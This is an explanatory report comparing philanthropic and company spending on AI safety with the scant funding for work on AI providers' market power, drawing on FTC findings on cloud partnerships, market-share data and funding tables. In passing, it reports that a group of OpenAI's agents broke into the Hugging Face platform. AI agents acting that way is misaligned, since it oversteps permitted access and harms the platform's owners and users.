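# How AI policy attention and funding are divided between safety research and the market power of AI providers

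## The two concerns, and what can be counted

Artificial intelligence (AI) policy covers the laws, public budgets, grants and campaigns through which governments, foundations, companies and advocacy groups try to shape how people build and use AI. Two of its concerns, safety research and the market power of AI providers, draw on the same limited money, staff and legislative time. AI safety research, which here includes the policy work that supports it, is work to stop AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. Provider market power is the ability of firms that supply AI chips, cloud computing or models to set prices and terms, or to exclude rivals, without losing customers.

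Testing a model for dangerous capabilities is typical safety work. Before a company releases a new model, testers might ask it to help plan a biological attack or break into a mock corporate network, then record how far it gets and how much it would help someone with little training. If the model performs these tasks well, the company can add safeguards, restrict access or hold the model back. Paying testers and drafting laws that require such tests also count as safety work.

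The standard example of a market power concern is a cloud provider's investment in an AI developer. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have each invested billions of dollars in a company that develops AI models, and the developer has promised in return to spend billions on the investor's cloud computing. A competition authority can examine such a deal without considering whether the model is dangerous. It asks whether rival developers can still get computing capacity on fair terms, and whether the developer could switch to another cloud provider.

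### From chips to applications

AI reaches its users through a chain of suppliers. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce American competition law, described this chain in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). Nvidia and AMD design specialised chips and pay manufacturers such as Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co. to make them. Cloud firms install the chips in data centres, connect and cool them, and rent out the capacity. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic need that capacity to train their models and to respond to each prompt a customer sends. The models reach users through chatbots, search engines, office software, and online catalogues where business customers choose among models from several developers.

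Amazon, Google and Microsoft work at nearly all these layers. They design their own AI chips, which customers can rent but not buy. They also run the largest clouds, build their own models and operate the catalogues (Bedrock, Vertex AI and the Azure AI Model Catalog). A developer that competes with Google's models may therefore rent its computing from Google and sell through Google's catalogue. A chip supplier can have similar power over the layers above it. Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, works only with Nvidia chips, so a developer that wants to change supplier has to rewrite the software that controls the hardware.

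Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, gave an economic reason to expect few firms at the frontier. Training a model is a large fixed cost, while serving one more user is cheap, so the average cost per user falls as the number of users grows. That average is F/q + c, where F is the cost of training, q the number of users and c the cost of serving each one. If a model costs $1 billion to train, the training cost per user is $100 with ten million users and $10 with a hundred million. The larger firm can therefore undercut the smaller one and still cover its costs. Vipra and Korinek concluded that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly, and warned that a firm in that position could extend its power into the applications built on its model. They expected intense competition among models behind the frontier.

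The fixed costs have grown quickly. In April 2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the cost of models then in training at close to $1 billion and expected it to reach $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. Data centres cost far more. The FTC staff recorded capital spending of $30.5 billion by Amazon in the first half of 2024, and of $19 billion by Microsoft and $13 billion by Alphabet, Google's parent, in a single quarter. At that pace the three companies together would spend about $190 billion a year. Not all of this spending was on AI, though Microsoft's finance chief said cloud computing and AI accounted for nearly all of Microsoft's share.

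### The FTC's study of cloud partnerships

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act allows the Commission to order companies to answer questions even when it has no enforcement case in view. In January 2024 it sent such orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI about three partnerships. The companies supplied information until September 2024, and the Commission voted 5–0 to let staff publish, according to the FTC. From press reports and company statements, staff compiled these sums:

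| Partnership | Reported investment | Developer's reported commitment to buy cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon–Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, before any commitment tied to Amazon's latest $4 billion |
| Google–Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

FTC staff called this arrangement circular spending. Part of the investment comes back to the investor as cloud revenue, so the investor risks less than the headline sum. One cloud firm listed the chance of a large cloud commitment first among its strategic reasons for the deal. According to another passage in the companies' documents, the risk was also lower because the cloud firm could resell the capacity or use it itself if the developer ran out of money.

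The contracts also gave the cloud firms equity or rights to profits, a share of revenue, and varying degrees of consultation, control and exclusivity. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until 2024. In at least one partnership, the developer had to keep the models on its partner's cloud as up to date as those on its own service, so it could not launch a new model on its own service first. The cloud firms also gained information. One received weekly revenue trends from its partner, and at least one planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. Another, quoted by the FTC, valued its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball" for future infrastructure needs. The developers benefited too, with discounted computing when others were waiting months for AI chips, help from the cloud firms' engineers, and access to those firms' business customers.

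Staff raised three competition concerns. First, the partnerships might affect who gets scarce computing capacity and engineers. In 2023 one of the cloud firms wrote internally that it could not serve a growing number of startups that needed short bursts of capacity and could not commit to long contracts. Second, the partnerships might make it hard for a developer to leave its cloud partner. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving them 17 months later. Third, a cloud firm might use confidential knowledge of its partner's methods, finances and customers to build rival products.

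These concerns describe what the contracts make possible. Staff did not assess the effect on competition, which would have required evidence from companies outside the five, and accused nobody of breaking the law. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, supported publication but objected to the whole chapter on possible implications, and advised readers to skip it or treat it with "tremendous skepticism". He thought the study did add valuable insights on the contract terms themselves, which staff took from the companies' own documents. His fellow Republican commissioner, Melissa Holyoak, joined him but also stressed the significant role of Google, Amazon and Microsoft in shaping AI markets. The lawyers Mackowski, Wise and Liberatore (2025), in *FTC Report On AI Sector Illuminates Future Enforcement*, took the two statements as a sign that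 the incoming majority would keep scrutinising the sector.

Some of those terms have since changed. Under an October 2025 agreement, Microsoft held roughly 27% of OpenAI, which OpenAI valued at about $135 billion, and kept exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology. The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology* reports that OpenAI also committed to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. In 2026 the companies ended the exclusivity, which loosened one of the restrictions that worried FTC staff. OpenAI may now serve its products through any cloud, and Microsoft holds a non-exclusive licence until 2032. But the practice of investing in one's own customers has spread. By the time the exclusivity ended, Amazon had backed a large OpenAI deal with its own cloud business, as Neowin's *OpenAI goes multi-cloud as Microsoft agreement shifts to non-exclusive* reported.

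### Why market power is hard to measure

Competition law depends on measurement. As Schrepel and Auer (2026) point out in *Special Issue*, a market share above a threshold can make a firm legally dominant, and a concentration index can determine whether a merger is examined more closely. The usual measures work badly in AI.

Economists measure market power most directly by the margin between price and marginal cost, (P − MC)/P, where marginal cost is the cost of serving one more unit. A firm with no power over price has a margin near zero. A chatbot subscription that sells for $20 a month and costs $4 to serve would have a margin of 80%, but the company could still be losing money because the formula leaves out the billions it spent on training. In *Assessing Antitrust Market Power for Digital Products*, Hovenkamp (2026) considers margins the more correct approach in principle but sees no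 workable way to include development costs for a product that keeps changing. He trusts market shares even less because customers of digital products can switch quickly or use several at once.

There is also the matter of which share to use. Thomas (2026), in *Market Share Analysis for Closed-Weight and Open-Weight AI Models*, examined turnover, token volume, downloads and web traffic, and found it difficult to get data that cover the whole market and that one can compare. (A token is the unit in which models process text, about three quarters of a word.)

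A provider's share of spending can differ greatly from its share of tokens processed. *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (Vercel, 2026) gives July 2026 figures for Vercel's gateway, which passes requests from applications to many different models. Anthropic took 65.1% of spending and handled 29.8% of tokens. Four Chinese labs that publish their models' weights, so that anyone can download and run them, took 8.6% of spending and handled 36% of tokens.

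The choice between spending and tokens affects the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which merger authorities use to measure concentration by adding up the squares of all firms' percentage shares. The American agencies' 2023 merger guidelines class a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. If Vercel's gateway were a market, Anthropic's share of spending alone would put the index above 4,200. For the same customers in the same month, the token shares of Anthropic, DeepSeek, OpenAI and Google, with an allowance for the smaller labs, would put it roughly between 1,800 and 2,000, close to the threshold.

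Vercel's gateway covers only part of the market, and it values every request at list price, which leaves out private discounts. On OpenRouter, a similar service, models with published weights produced 69.1% of classified tokens in June 2026, according to the investor Tomasz Tunguz. Their share on Vercel that month was 29%. Both services are also small compared with AI providers' direct channels. The venture capital firm a16z reported in late 2025 that OpenRouter had passed one trillion tokens a day, while OpenAI's own developer service averaged about 8.6 trillion.

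Download counts can only compare models that people can download. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, used them with several other measures to establish that Chinese open models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025. Companies that keep their weights private, such as Anthropic, have no downloads to count, however large their sales. Web traffic has the opposite bias, towards chatbots that people visit in a browser. When Vipra and Korinek used it in 2023, they had to guess Microsoft's share from the rise in visits to bing.com, because the chatbot was part of the search engine.

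Even an exact market share figure would not show whether a firm could raise its prices. In *Competition in Generative AI*, Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026) studied card payments by 174 million American consumers and found that the major AI services kept only 20% to 45% of their paying customers from one year to the next. Switching rose when a rival released a major model. They concluded that growing similarity among services will keep prices down unless one provider pulls well ahead in quality. The study is good evidence about household subscriptions, which only about 2.9% of American consumers had in April 2026, but it has little bearing on a company that has built its products around one supplier, and even less on a developer with a multi-billion-dollar cloud contract.

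Falling prices are weaker evidence of competition than they seem. The trade association CCIA (2026), which represents large technology companies, cites them and frequent changes of market leader as signs of a competitive market. Fortune (2026) reported data from the spending platform Ramp showing that the average price American businesses paid for a million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to 68 cents in September. But buyers were moving to cheaper models over the same period, which lowers the average even if no provider cuts its prices. Vercel separated the effect of this shift from that of price changes in its own data. Its average price per token fell 13.6% in July, but would have stayed about flat with June's mix of models.

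Anthropic's position on that gateway is a fair test of the definition of market power. Its tokens cost 4.4 times the average of everyone else's, and customers can change models there by editing one line of code, yet it kept most of the spending. That could reflect power over price or a better product whose advantage lasts until the next release, and market share alone is not enough to tell which. *Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets* (Aoki, 2026) proposes a dashboard that tracks market share alongside entry, innovation, changes of rank, switching and access to strategic inputs. Access to inputs matters especially because nearly all the evidence of lively competition comes from the model layer, while the FTC's concerns were mostly about the cloud. *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (Wheeler, 2026) also warns that today's rivalry may not last, because a crash could let dominant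 firms absorb their rivals.

### Counting effort

People who argue about AI priorities often mix up four measures of how much effort goes into each concern: money pledged, money paid, staff and legislative text.

A pledge is a promise to pay, often spread over years and sometimes conditional. A foundation that announces $10 million over five years pledges the full amount at once but might pay about $2 million a year. Even careful writers don't always separate the two. FTC staff wrote that Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI by September 2024, citing a filing in which Microsoft reported "total funding commitments" of that amount. Their $2.55 billion figure for Google includes an agreement to invest *up to* $2 billion.

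Staff numbers include work that grant databases don't record, such as the months a government lawyer spends on a merger file. But one official may handle both concerns, and a headcount doesn't show how the hours divide. Policy attention, meaning the time and text that public bodies give to an issue, also includes legislative text. This takes little effort to produce, and a legislator can introduce a bill that never gets a hearing. Counting bills gives a single clause on competition the same weight as a whole act, while counting provisions gives more weight to long-winded drafting. Bills, officials and dollars have no common unit, so a claim that one concern gets ten times as much as the other means little until the speaker says what is being counted.

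Double counting is harder to avoid. Some grants study how AI could concentrate power, meaning how a few companies, states or individuals could gain economic or political control over AI. A funder worried about a small group using AI to seize a government will file such a grant under safety, while one worried about the dominance of a few technology companies will file it under market power. Suppose a foundation spends $8 million on safety testing, $1 million on competition research and $1 million on power concentration. The ratio of safety to market power spending is nine to one if the last grant counts as safety, and four to one if it counts as market power. If one analyst totals safety funding, another totals market power funding, and both include that grant, their totals add up to $11 million, although the foundation spent $10 million.

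Sorting by funder does not solve the problem. Jai Vipra wrote the paper on market concentration with a fellowship from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation that works largely on the risks of advanced AI. Anyone tallying funding by institution would probably count the fellowship as safety funding, although it helped pay for a study of monopoly.

The following sections therefore classify work as market-power work only when its stated subject is provider competition or economic power, and they list mixed work separately. Vipra and Korinek's paper qualifies because its title names that subject. If the description of the imaginary grant on power concentration covers both companies and political takeover, the grant is mixed, and the foundation's budget divides into $8 million for safety, $1 million for market power and $1 million for mixed work. This rule tends to undercount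 market-power work because it leaves out projects that would weaken dominant firms but aren't described that way, such as a grant for public computing capacity that its funder describes only as support for science.

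## What foundations and companies spend on AI safety

Philanthropic funders committed between about $390 million and $550 million to AI safety in 2025. The total for 2026 will probably be between $1.2 billion and $1.8 billion. Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the money in both years, under both the low and high estimates. AI companies may spend as much or more on their own safety work, but they publish too little for outsiders to calculate the total.

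Spending on AI safety was small until recently. The Centre for Effective Altruism estimated the total at about $9 million in 2017. The careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated about $40 million for 2019, but it counted only money from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reason to work out how to help others most, and relied on one foundation's grants database. The philosopher Toby Ord put spending on reducing AI risk in 2020 at $10 million to $50 million. A growth rate can't be calculated from these figures, because the first covers the whole field, the second only one group of donors, and the third is a guess with a fivefold range. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, spent about $46 million in 2023 on research into the risks of advanced AI.

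### The largest funders

Coefficient Giving's money comes mostly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving's commitments to "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding" (recruiting and training people) were $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and were on track to exceed $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. These figures may leave out grants for AI policy, and biosecurity has a separate budget.

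Coefficient also lists its grants publicly. Its 2025 entries in the two funds that pay for most of its AI work total about $400 million, though one of these funds covers catastrophic risks in general and may include grants unrelated to AI. The lists are incomplete and slow to be updated. By July 2026 the main AI fund showed 46 grants for the year, compared with 184 for 2025, even though Coefficient's commitments nearly tripled in 2026. Larger grants explain some of the drop, since most of Coefficient's catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million were made in 2026.

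Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors and runs its own funds, directed more than $60 million in 2025, but that sum includes work on nuclear weapons and other risks. The firmest figure for AI alone comes from Longview's page *Frontier AI Fund*, which describes a private fund that raised $20 million and paid out $11.1 million between December 2024 and September 2025.

Longview's 2026 figure of $354 million is an estimate based on its website's running total for AI risk since 2018. That total rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026, an increase of $177 million in half a year, which we doubled, assuming the second half will match the first. The $89 million looks low. Longview more than doubled its giving in 2025, so it gave at most about $30 million in 2024, and those two years alone could account for the $89 million, leaving nothing for 2018 to 2023.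 Longview's giving in those two years may include grants for other risks, which would explain the discrepancy. But if the website was out of date in December, some of the $177 million was given before 2026.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, had holdings worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to its tax filing, making it the largest charity in the United States by assets (Slashdot, *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion*, 2026, quoting the New York Times). It awarded about $41 million that year to more than 200 organisations, but almost none of this went to safety work. The Associated Press (2025) reported that OpenAI had asked for projects on AI literacy, civic life and economic opportunity, and that few of the recipients worked mainly on technology.

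In 2026 the Foundation began to fund safety under the heading "AI resilience". Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who runs the programme, wrote in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants. His *Resilience in the age of AI* divides the programme into biological defence, cyber defence, the safety of AI models, and the effects of AI on young people. If the four areas got equal shares, model safety would receive about $33 million. A broader estimate of safety funding could reach $250 million if it counts defences against misuse and assumes that the programme kept growing after June.

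The Foundation's headline numbers are much larger. It has promised $25 billion for AI resilience and curing diseases, without a timetable. By December it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Much of this is for causes other than AI safety. The Foundation announced $100 million for life sciences in April and added more than $125 million for scientific datasets (Mahajan and Trefethen, *Public Data for Health*, 2026). A further $50 million went to 163 local charities, listed in the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026). At the start of October, the latest item about resilience on the Foundation's website was still Zaremba's essay, which lists no recipients.

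Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, gave about $30 million in 2025 and plans to give up to $100 million in 2026. It funds work on AI misuse, cooperation between AI systems and AI welfare, and also has programmes on democracy and farm animals. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes the money of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, recommended about $35 million across 89 grants in 2025, most of them on AI, and expects $20 million to $40 million in 2026. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, put $10 million into academic AI safety research in 2025 and may double that in 2026. Lightcone Commons, founded in 2026, planned to give about $20 million in its first round.

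The remaining funds are small. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund has raised $30 million over three years, or about $10 million a year. Manifund, a platform where donors and appointed regrantors choose projects in public, distributes about $6 million a year, and the Long-Term Future Fund perhaps $3 million. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, expected to make about $4 million in grants in 2026. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* reports just over $1 million in grants.

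### Adding it up

The low columns below include only money that fairly firm evidence shows went to AI safety. They include half of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money, because the "most" that went to AI safety could be little more than half. They include nothing from Macroscopic, which doesn't break down its giving by cause. The high columns use the highest figure for each funder.

| Funder ($ million) | 2025 low | 2025 high | 2026 low | 2026 high |
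|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 351 | 400 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Longview | 11 | 60 | 177 | 354 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0 | 33 | 250 |
| Macroscopic | 0 | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 18 | 35 | 10 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Smaller funds | 0 | 19 | 1 | 24 |
| **Total** | **390** | **554** | **1,221** | **1,808** |

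The largest distortion comes from treating commitments as payments. Coefficient recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress. Both grants count in full towards 2026, although together they are worth about $58 million a year. If Coefficient pays half of each year's commitments in that year and half in the next, its payments would be about $260 million in 2025 (the average of $168 million and $351 million) and about $675 million in 2026. The low totals would fall to roughly $300 million and $900 million. Spending would still triple, but the field would receive much less money in those years than was announced.

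Some money is counted twice because some funders give to or through others, but this affects the totals less than one might expect. Coefficient funds BlueDot, which makes its own grants, the Tactical Opportunities Fund gives through Manifund, and Lightcone Commons draws on Tallinn, Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund. In 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund received $3.1 million from Open Philanthropy and paid out $6.7 million, so adding the two funders' totals would have overstated spending by up to $3.1 million. Even if every dollar from Lightcone Commons and the smaller funds in 2026 were also counted in another row, the high total would drop by only $44 million, a quarter of what doubling Longview's half-year figure adds.

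The table measures organised philanthropy, so it omits gifts that donors keep private, relevant research that universities pay for out of general science budgets, and money from government safety institutes. A few large unpublished gifts could push the true figure above the high column.

### Research, policy and training

Funders rarely divide their totals by type of work. Coefficient reports its funding for research, security and field-building as one sum. Longview's Frontier AI Fund gave $11.1 million to 18 organisations working on research, engineering, field-building, communications and advocacy, but does not break down the total by activity.

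Technical research probably gets the largest share. Of the four big 2026 grants that Coefficient describes, $160 million goes to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, and more than $70 million to Redwood. (Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.) Epoch gets $68 million for data and public information. The last $10 million, which is partly for recruitment, will help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute to draw leading mathematicians into safety research. Research therefore gets about three quarters of the money in these four grants. However, Coefficient chose which grants to publicise, and large laboratories need more money than policy groups because they have to buy computing capacity.

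Funding for policy work is smaller but no longer marginal. Coefficient Giving writes in its recruitment material that it expects each new AI policy grantmaker to allocate tens of millions of dollars a year. Five such grantmakers could allocate more than $100 million a year, which is more than any funder except Coefficient gave to all AI safety work in 2025. Spending on training is harder to identify. It covers fellowships, courses, career grants and shared offices, and many participants go on to do research or policy work that another grant pays for.

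### Dependence on a few donors

Coefficient made between 72% and 90% of the commitments in the 2025 columns, and between 55% and 82% of those in the 2026 columns. Moskovitz and Tuna contributed most of the $7 billion that Coefficient has given away since it began, according to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Other donors are becoming more important. They gave more than $200 million across all causes in a year when total giving was around $1 billion, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*. If they also supplied a fifth of the AI budget, Moskovitz and Tuna gave about $280 million for AI safety in 2025, or between half and three quarters of the field's philanthropic funding.

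Small donors provide very little of the money for AI safety. More than 2,000 people gave to Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund*, which Longview is now closing. The fund has granted about $3.5 million since 2022 across AI, pandemics and other risks. The single grant to Resolution is 46 times that amount.

A few employees also have wide discretion over how the money is spent. Coefficient has simplified its approvals so that a typical grant needs active sign-off from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. It approved Tsimerman's grant 12 days after the first conversation. Its staff argue that there are too few grantmakers for the available money. *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post, describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to spend tens of billions of dollars within several years but depend on very few advisers to find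 projects. An organisation that is hiring has a reason to stress the shortage, but the speed of recent decisions is consistent with there being one.

Concentrated funding makes organisations in the field more likely to make the same mistakes at the same time. Coefficient attributes much of its urgency to shorter "timelines", its staff's estimates of when AI will transform the world. One of its teams plans specifically for that happening within a few years, though Coefficient thinks most of its grants would be worthwhile even if progress took longer. Still, when one funder changes its forecast, hundreds of organisations may change their plans together, and a researcher who disagrees has few other places to apply for funding.

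Individual donors' tastes also shape which subjects get funded. Tallinn's priorities include speed limits for AI development, liability laws and off-switches. Longview helped start a field of research on digital sentience, and Macroscopic funds work on AI welfare. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that the organisation spends less on American democracy partly because the subject is less neglected than others. Favouring neglected subjects makes sense because an extra dollar usually achieves more where few others are giving, but it relies on the funder's own judgement of what others already cover.

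Many of these donors also have financial ties to the companies whose risks they study. The investors Anthropic named when it announced its first large funding round in 2021 included Tallinn, Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, which later became Macroscopic. The OpenAI Foundation's financial tie is even stronger because nearly all its wealth is OpenAI equity and rights to more. A policy that sharply reduced OpenAI's profits would leave the Foundation less able to make grants.

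Such donors may prefer technical research to campaigns that would reduce the value of their holdings, and market power is an especially awkward subject for them. Tallinn's record is evidence against a simple version of this suspicion, since he invested in Anthropic but also funds efforts to restrict the whole industry. Redwood's record is also evidence against it. OpenAI called in Redwood after a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Redwood had received $36 million from Coefficient the previous November, and Berger said such infrastructure "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". He also denied that Coefficient was an "Anthropic Foundation". In any case, a donor's influence would show mainly in the proposals that nobody submits, which grant lists do not record.

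### Forecasts of new money

Much more philanthropic money may arrive soon, mostly from shareholders in the AI companies. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that stock-market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370 billion in new charitable assets. If the owners gave away 10% of that each year, the total would be close to $40 billion a year, which Berger compared to four or five Gates Foundations. Much depends on those two listings, as Stan (2026) stresses in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic had filed its registration document with the American securities regulator by late October.

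*AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) models scenarios for how much AI safety funding could come from shares held by the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders. It estimates what fraction of the shares they can sell, how much of the proceeds they pay out each year, and how much of that payout goes to AI safety in a strict sense. In the central scenario, annual funding rises from $410 million in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, when both the foundation and the founders can sell, and then stays nearly flat until 2035.

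The model also assumes a limit on how fast the field can grow. It assumes that organisations could responsibly spend only $920 million in 2028, and that about $20 billion would be left unspent by the end of 2032. Anthropic's founders would provide 54% of the money in the central scenario. If their stake in Anthropic were one percentage point larger or smaller, annual safety funding would change by about $326 million, more than the model's estimate for the entire field in 2025.

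That 2025 estimate is $220 million, less than Coefficient alone committed. A strict definition and the gap between commitments and payments may account for the difference. But the near-term projections already look too low, because Coefficient's 2026 commitments are more than double the model's figure for all donors in 2027 and exceed its estimate of what the field could absorb in 2028. This suggests that the jump projected for 2028 has partly begun, funded by an existing donor, although grantees will hold some of the money for years and may not spend it well. The later figures depend on private valuations and the intentions of a handful of people, and PierreChuzeville calls the model a scenario, not a forecast.

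### What AI companies disclose

Anthropic has come closest to publishing a safety budget. In September 2026 it proposed several public measures of AI development, including how a laboratory divides its computing capacity (compute). Safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's research and development compute between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

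Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, as Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. That total includes the cost of serving customers, while the 6% safety share applies only to research and development. Safety would have cost about $300 million that quarter if research and development took 50% of all compute, or $150 million if it took 25%. Both estimates assume that one week in July was typical.

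Even so, the lower figure comes to $600 million a year for a single company, excluding salaries, which is more than all the philanthropic commitments in the table for 2025. Earlier outside estimates were far smaller because they were based on staff numbers. The usual method multiplies the number of safety researchers by a typical salary, then by about two to cover taxes, offices and equipment. Around 2024 it gave roughly $32 million a year for Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the smaller company Conjecture together, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. The inputs were weak, since Anthropic's safety team, for example, might have had 10 members or 40. The multiplier came from the accounts of two nonprofits, whose total expenses were 1.6 and 3.3 times their wage bills, and a frontier laboratory buys far more compute per researcher than either nonprofit.

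Even with better data, researchers would still have to decide what counts as safety spending. Companies train models to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, which makes the models both safer and easier to sell. OpenAI said in August 2026 that new safety monitoring added about 20% to its compute needs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). On $100 million of computing, that would be $20 million, which could be counted as safety spending or as an ordinary cost of running AI agents.

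Some pledges combine safety with marketing. In September 2026, OpenAI committed $1 billion to protect essential services from cyberattacks, including training, technical help and its own AI tools, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). If OpenAI values those tools at the price customers pay, the programme will cost it less than $1 billion. The recipients may also become paying customers later. The $1 billion should not be counted in a total for safety research.

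Grants to outside researchers are easier to trace and much smaller. The AI Safety Fund, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched in 2023 with some philanthropic money, began with about $10 million. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a round of more than $5 million for 11 recipients. OpenAI offered another $10 million for outside safety research in December 2023 and pledged $2 million in November 2026 in *Supporting research on AI and children’s safety*. Several companies also run fellowships, though Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026) notes that Google's programmes cover many AI topics and aren't always labelled as safety programmes. Company grants with published amounts total tens of millions of dollars over three years.

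In July 2023 OpenAI said that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the computing capacity it had already secured to controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It disbanded the team responsible in May 2024. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has since proposed a policy of minimum compute shares for safety research that outsiders can inspect.

The economist Li Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models a laboratory that divides its compute among customers, safety research and research that makes models more capable. In the model, shifting compute from customers to safety research does not change when new capabilities arrive, while shifting it from capability research delays them and gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate. In the baseline case, shifting compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers the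 probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is smaller. These percentages depend on assumptions about how quickly safety research produces results, which nobody has measured.

Gan also finds that a laboratory loses little by fixing a constant safety share before it knows how productive the research will be, unless the safety work also advances capabilities. Much of what companies now call safety work does advance capabilities, and a company required to devote a minimum share to safety could comply by relabelling work it already does. An outsider would have to see individual projects to detect the relabelling. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal data and let them monitor figures such as its division of compute.

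## What foundations spend on AI market power

Very few foundation grants are explicitly about the market power of AI providers. The clearest example is a European fellowship programme that gave eight research teams a total of $479,000. Philanthropic funders committed between $390 million and $554 million to AI safety in 2025, at least 800 times as much. Counting all anti-monopoly and "public-interest AI" grants, a loose label for work meant to make AI serve workers, schools, artists and democratic institutions, lowers the ratio to between 3 and 40 to one. Most of the additional money has little to do with competition among AI providers.

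### From anti-monopoly to AI

The American anti-monopoly movement predates the AI boom. In Freund's *Anti-Monopoly Money* (2019), Barry Lynn, head of the Open Markets Institute think tank, traces the monopoly problem to the Reagan administration. He argues that the antitrust laws stayed the same, but officials began applying them to promote efficiency and stopped considering the political power of large firms.

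In October 2019 the movement got its own funder, the Anti-Monopoly Fund. Chris Hughes, a Facebook co-founder, launched it at the Economic Security Project, a nonprofit that until then had mainly promoted a guaranteed income. Earlier that year, Hughes had called for the break-up of Facebook.

The Fund started with $10 million and planned to operate until March 2021, according to Justice Catalyst (2019), one of its early partners. Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of eBay's founder, gave $1 million, and the Hewlett Foundation's grant record *Hopewell Fund* shows another $650,000. The Economic Security Project later reported that it had put $11.34 million into the field, including $9.74 million in 122 grants to 81 people and organisations. The grants averaged about $80,000, and Hughes paid the running costs. Over the roughly three years since the launch, the grants came to a little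 more than $3 million a year, for work covering the whole American economy. In 2026 Coefficient Giving committed $10 million, the same amount the Fund had started with, to one mathematician's new institute.

The Anti-Monopoly Fund's main causes included regulating Big Tech and addressing unequal access to vaccines, and it also supported work on farming, music and working conditions. Its first round of funding, about $3 million, included money for the Open Markets Institute (Economic Security Project, *Anti-Monopoly Fund announces first round of investments*, 2019). The Fund also helped launch the American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns for stronger competition policy. The Fund stayed open past its planned closing date, and in August 2022 the Ford Foundation gave it $750,000 for two more years. All of this is anti-monopoly spending, but very little of it could count as AI spending.

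Technology money had already caused trouble for Lynn's group, Open Markets, which was part of the think tank New America until 2017. According to Lynn, Alphabet's Eric Schmidt complained to New America after Lynn praised a $2.7 billion European antitrust penalty against Google, and New America expelled the group soon afterwards. New America's head, Anne-Marie Slaughter, denied any connection and blamed Lynn's lack of collegiality. Either way, a group that campaigns against technology companies has fewer wealthy technology donors to turn to than one that studies AI safety.

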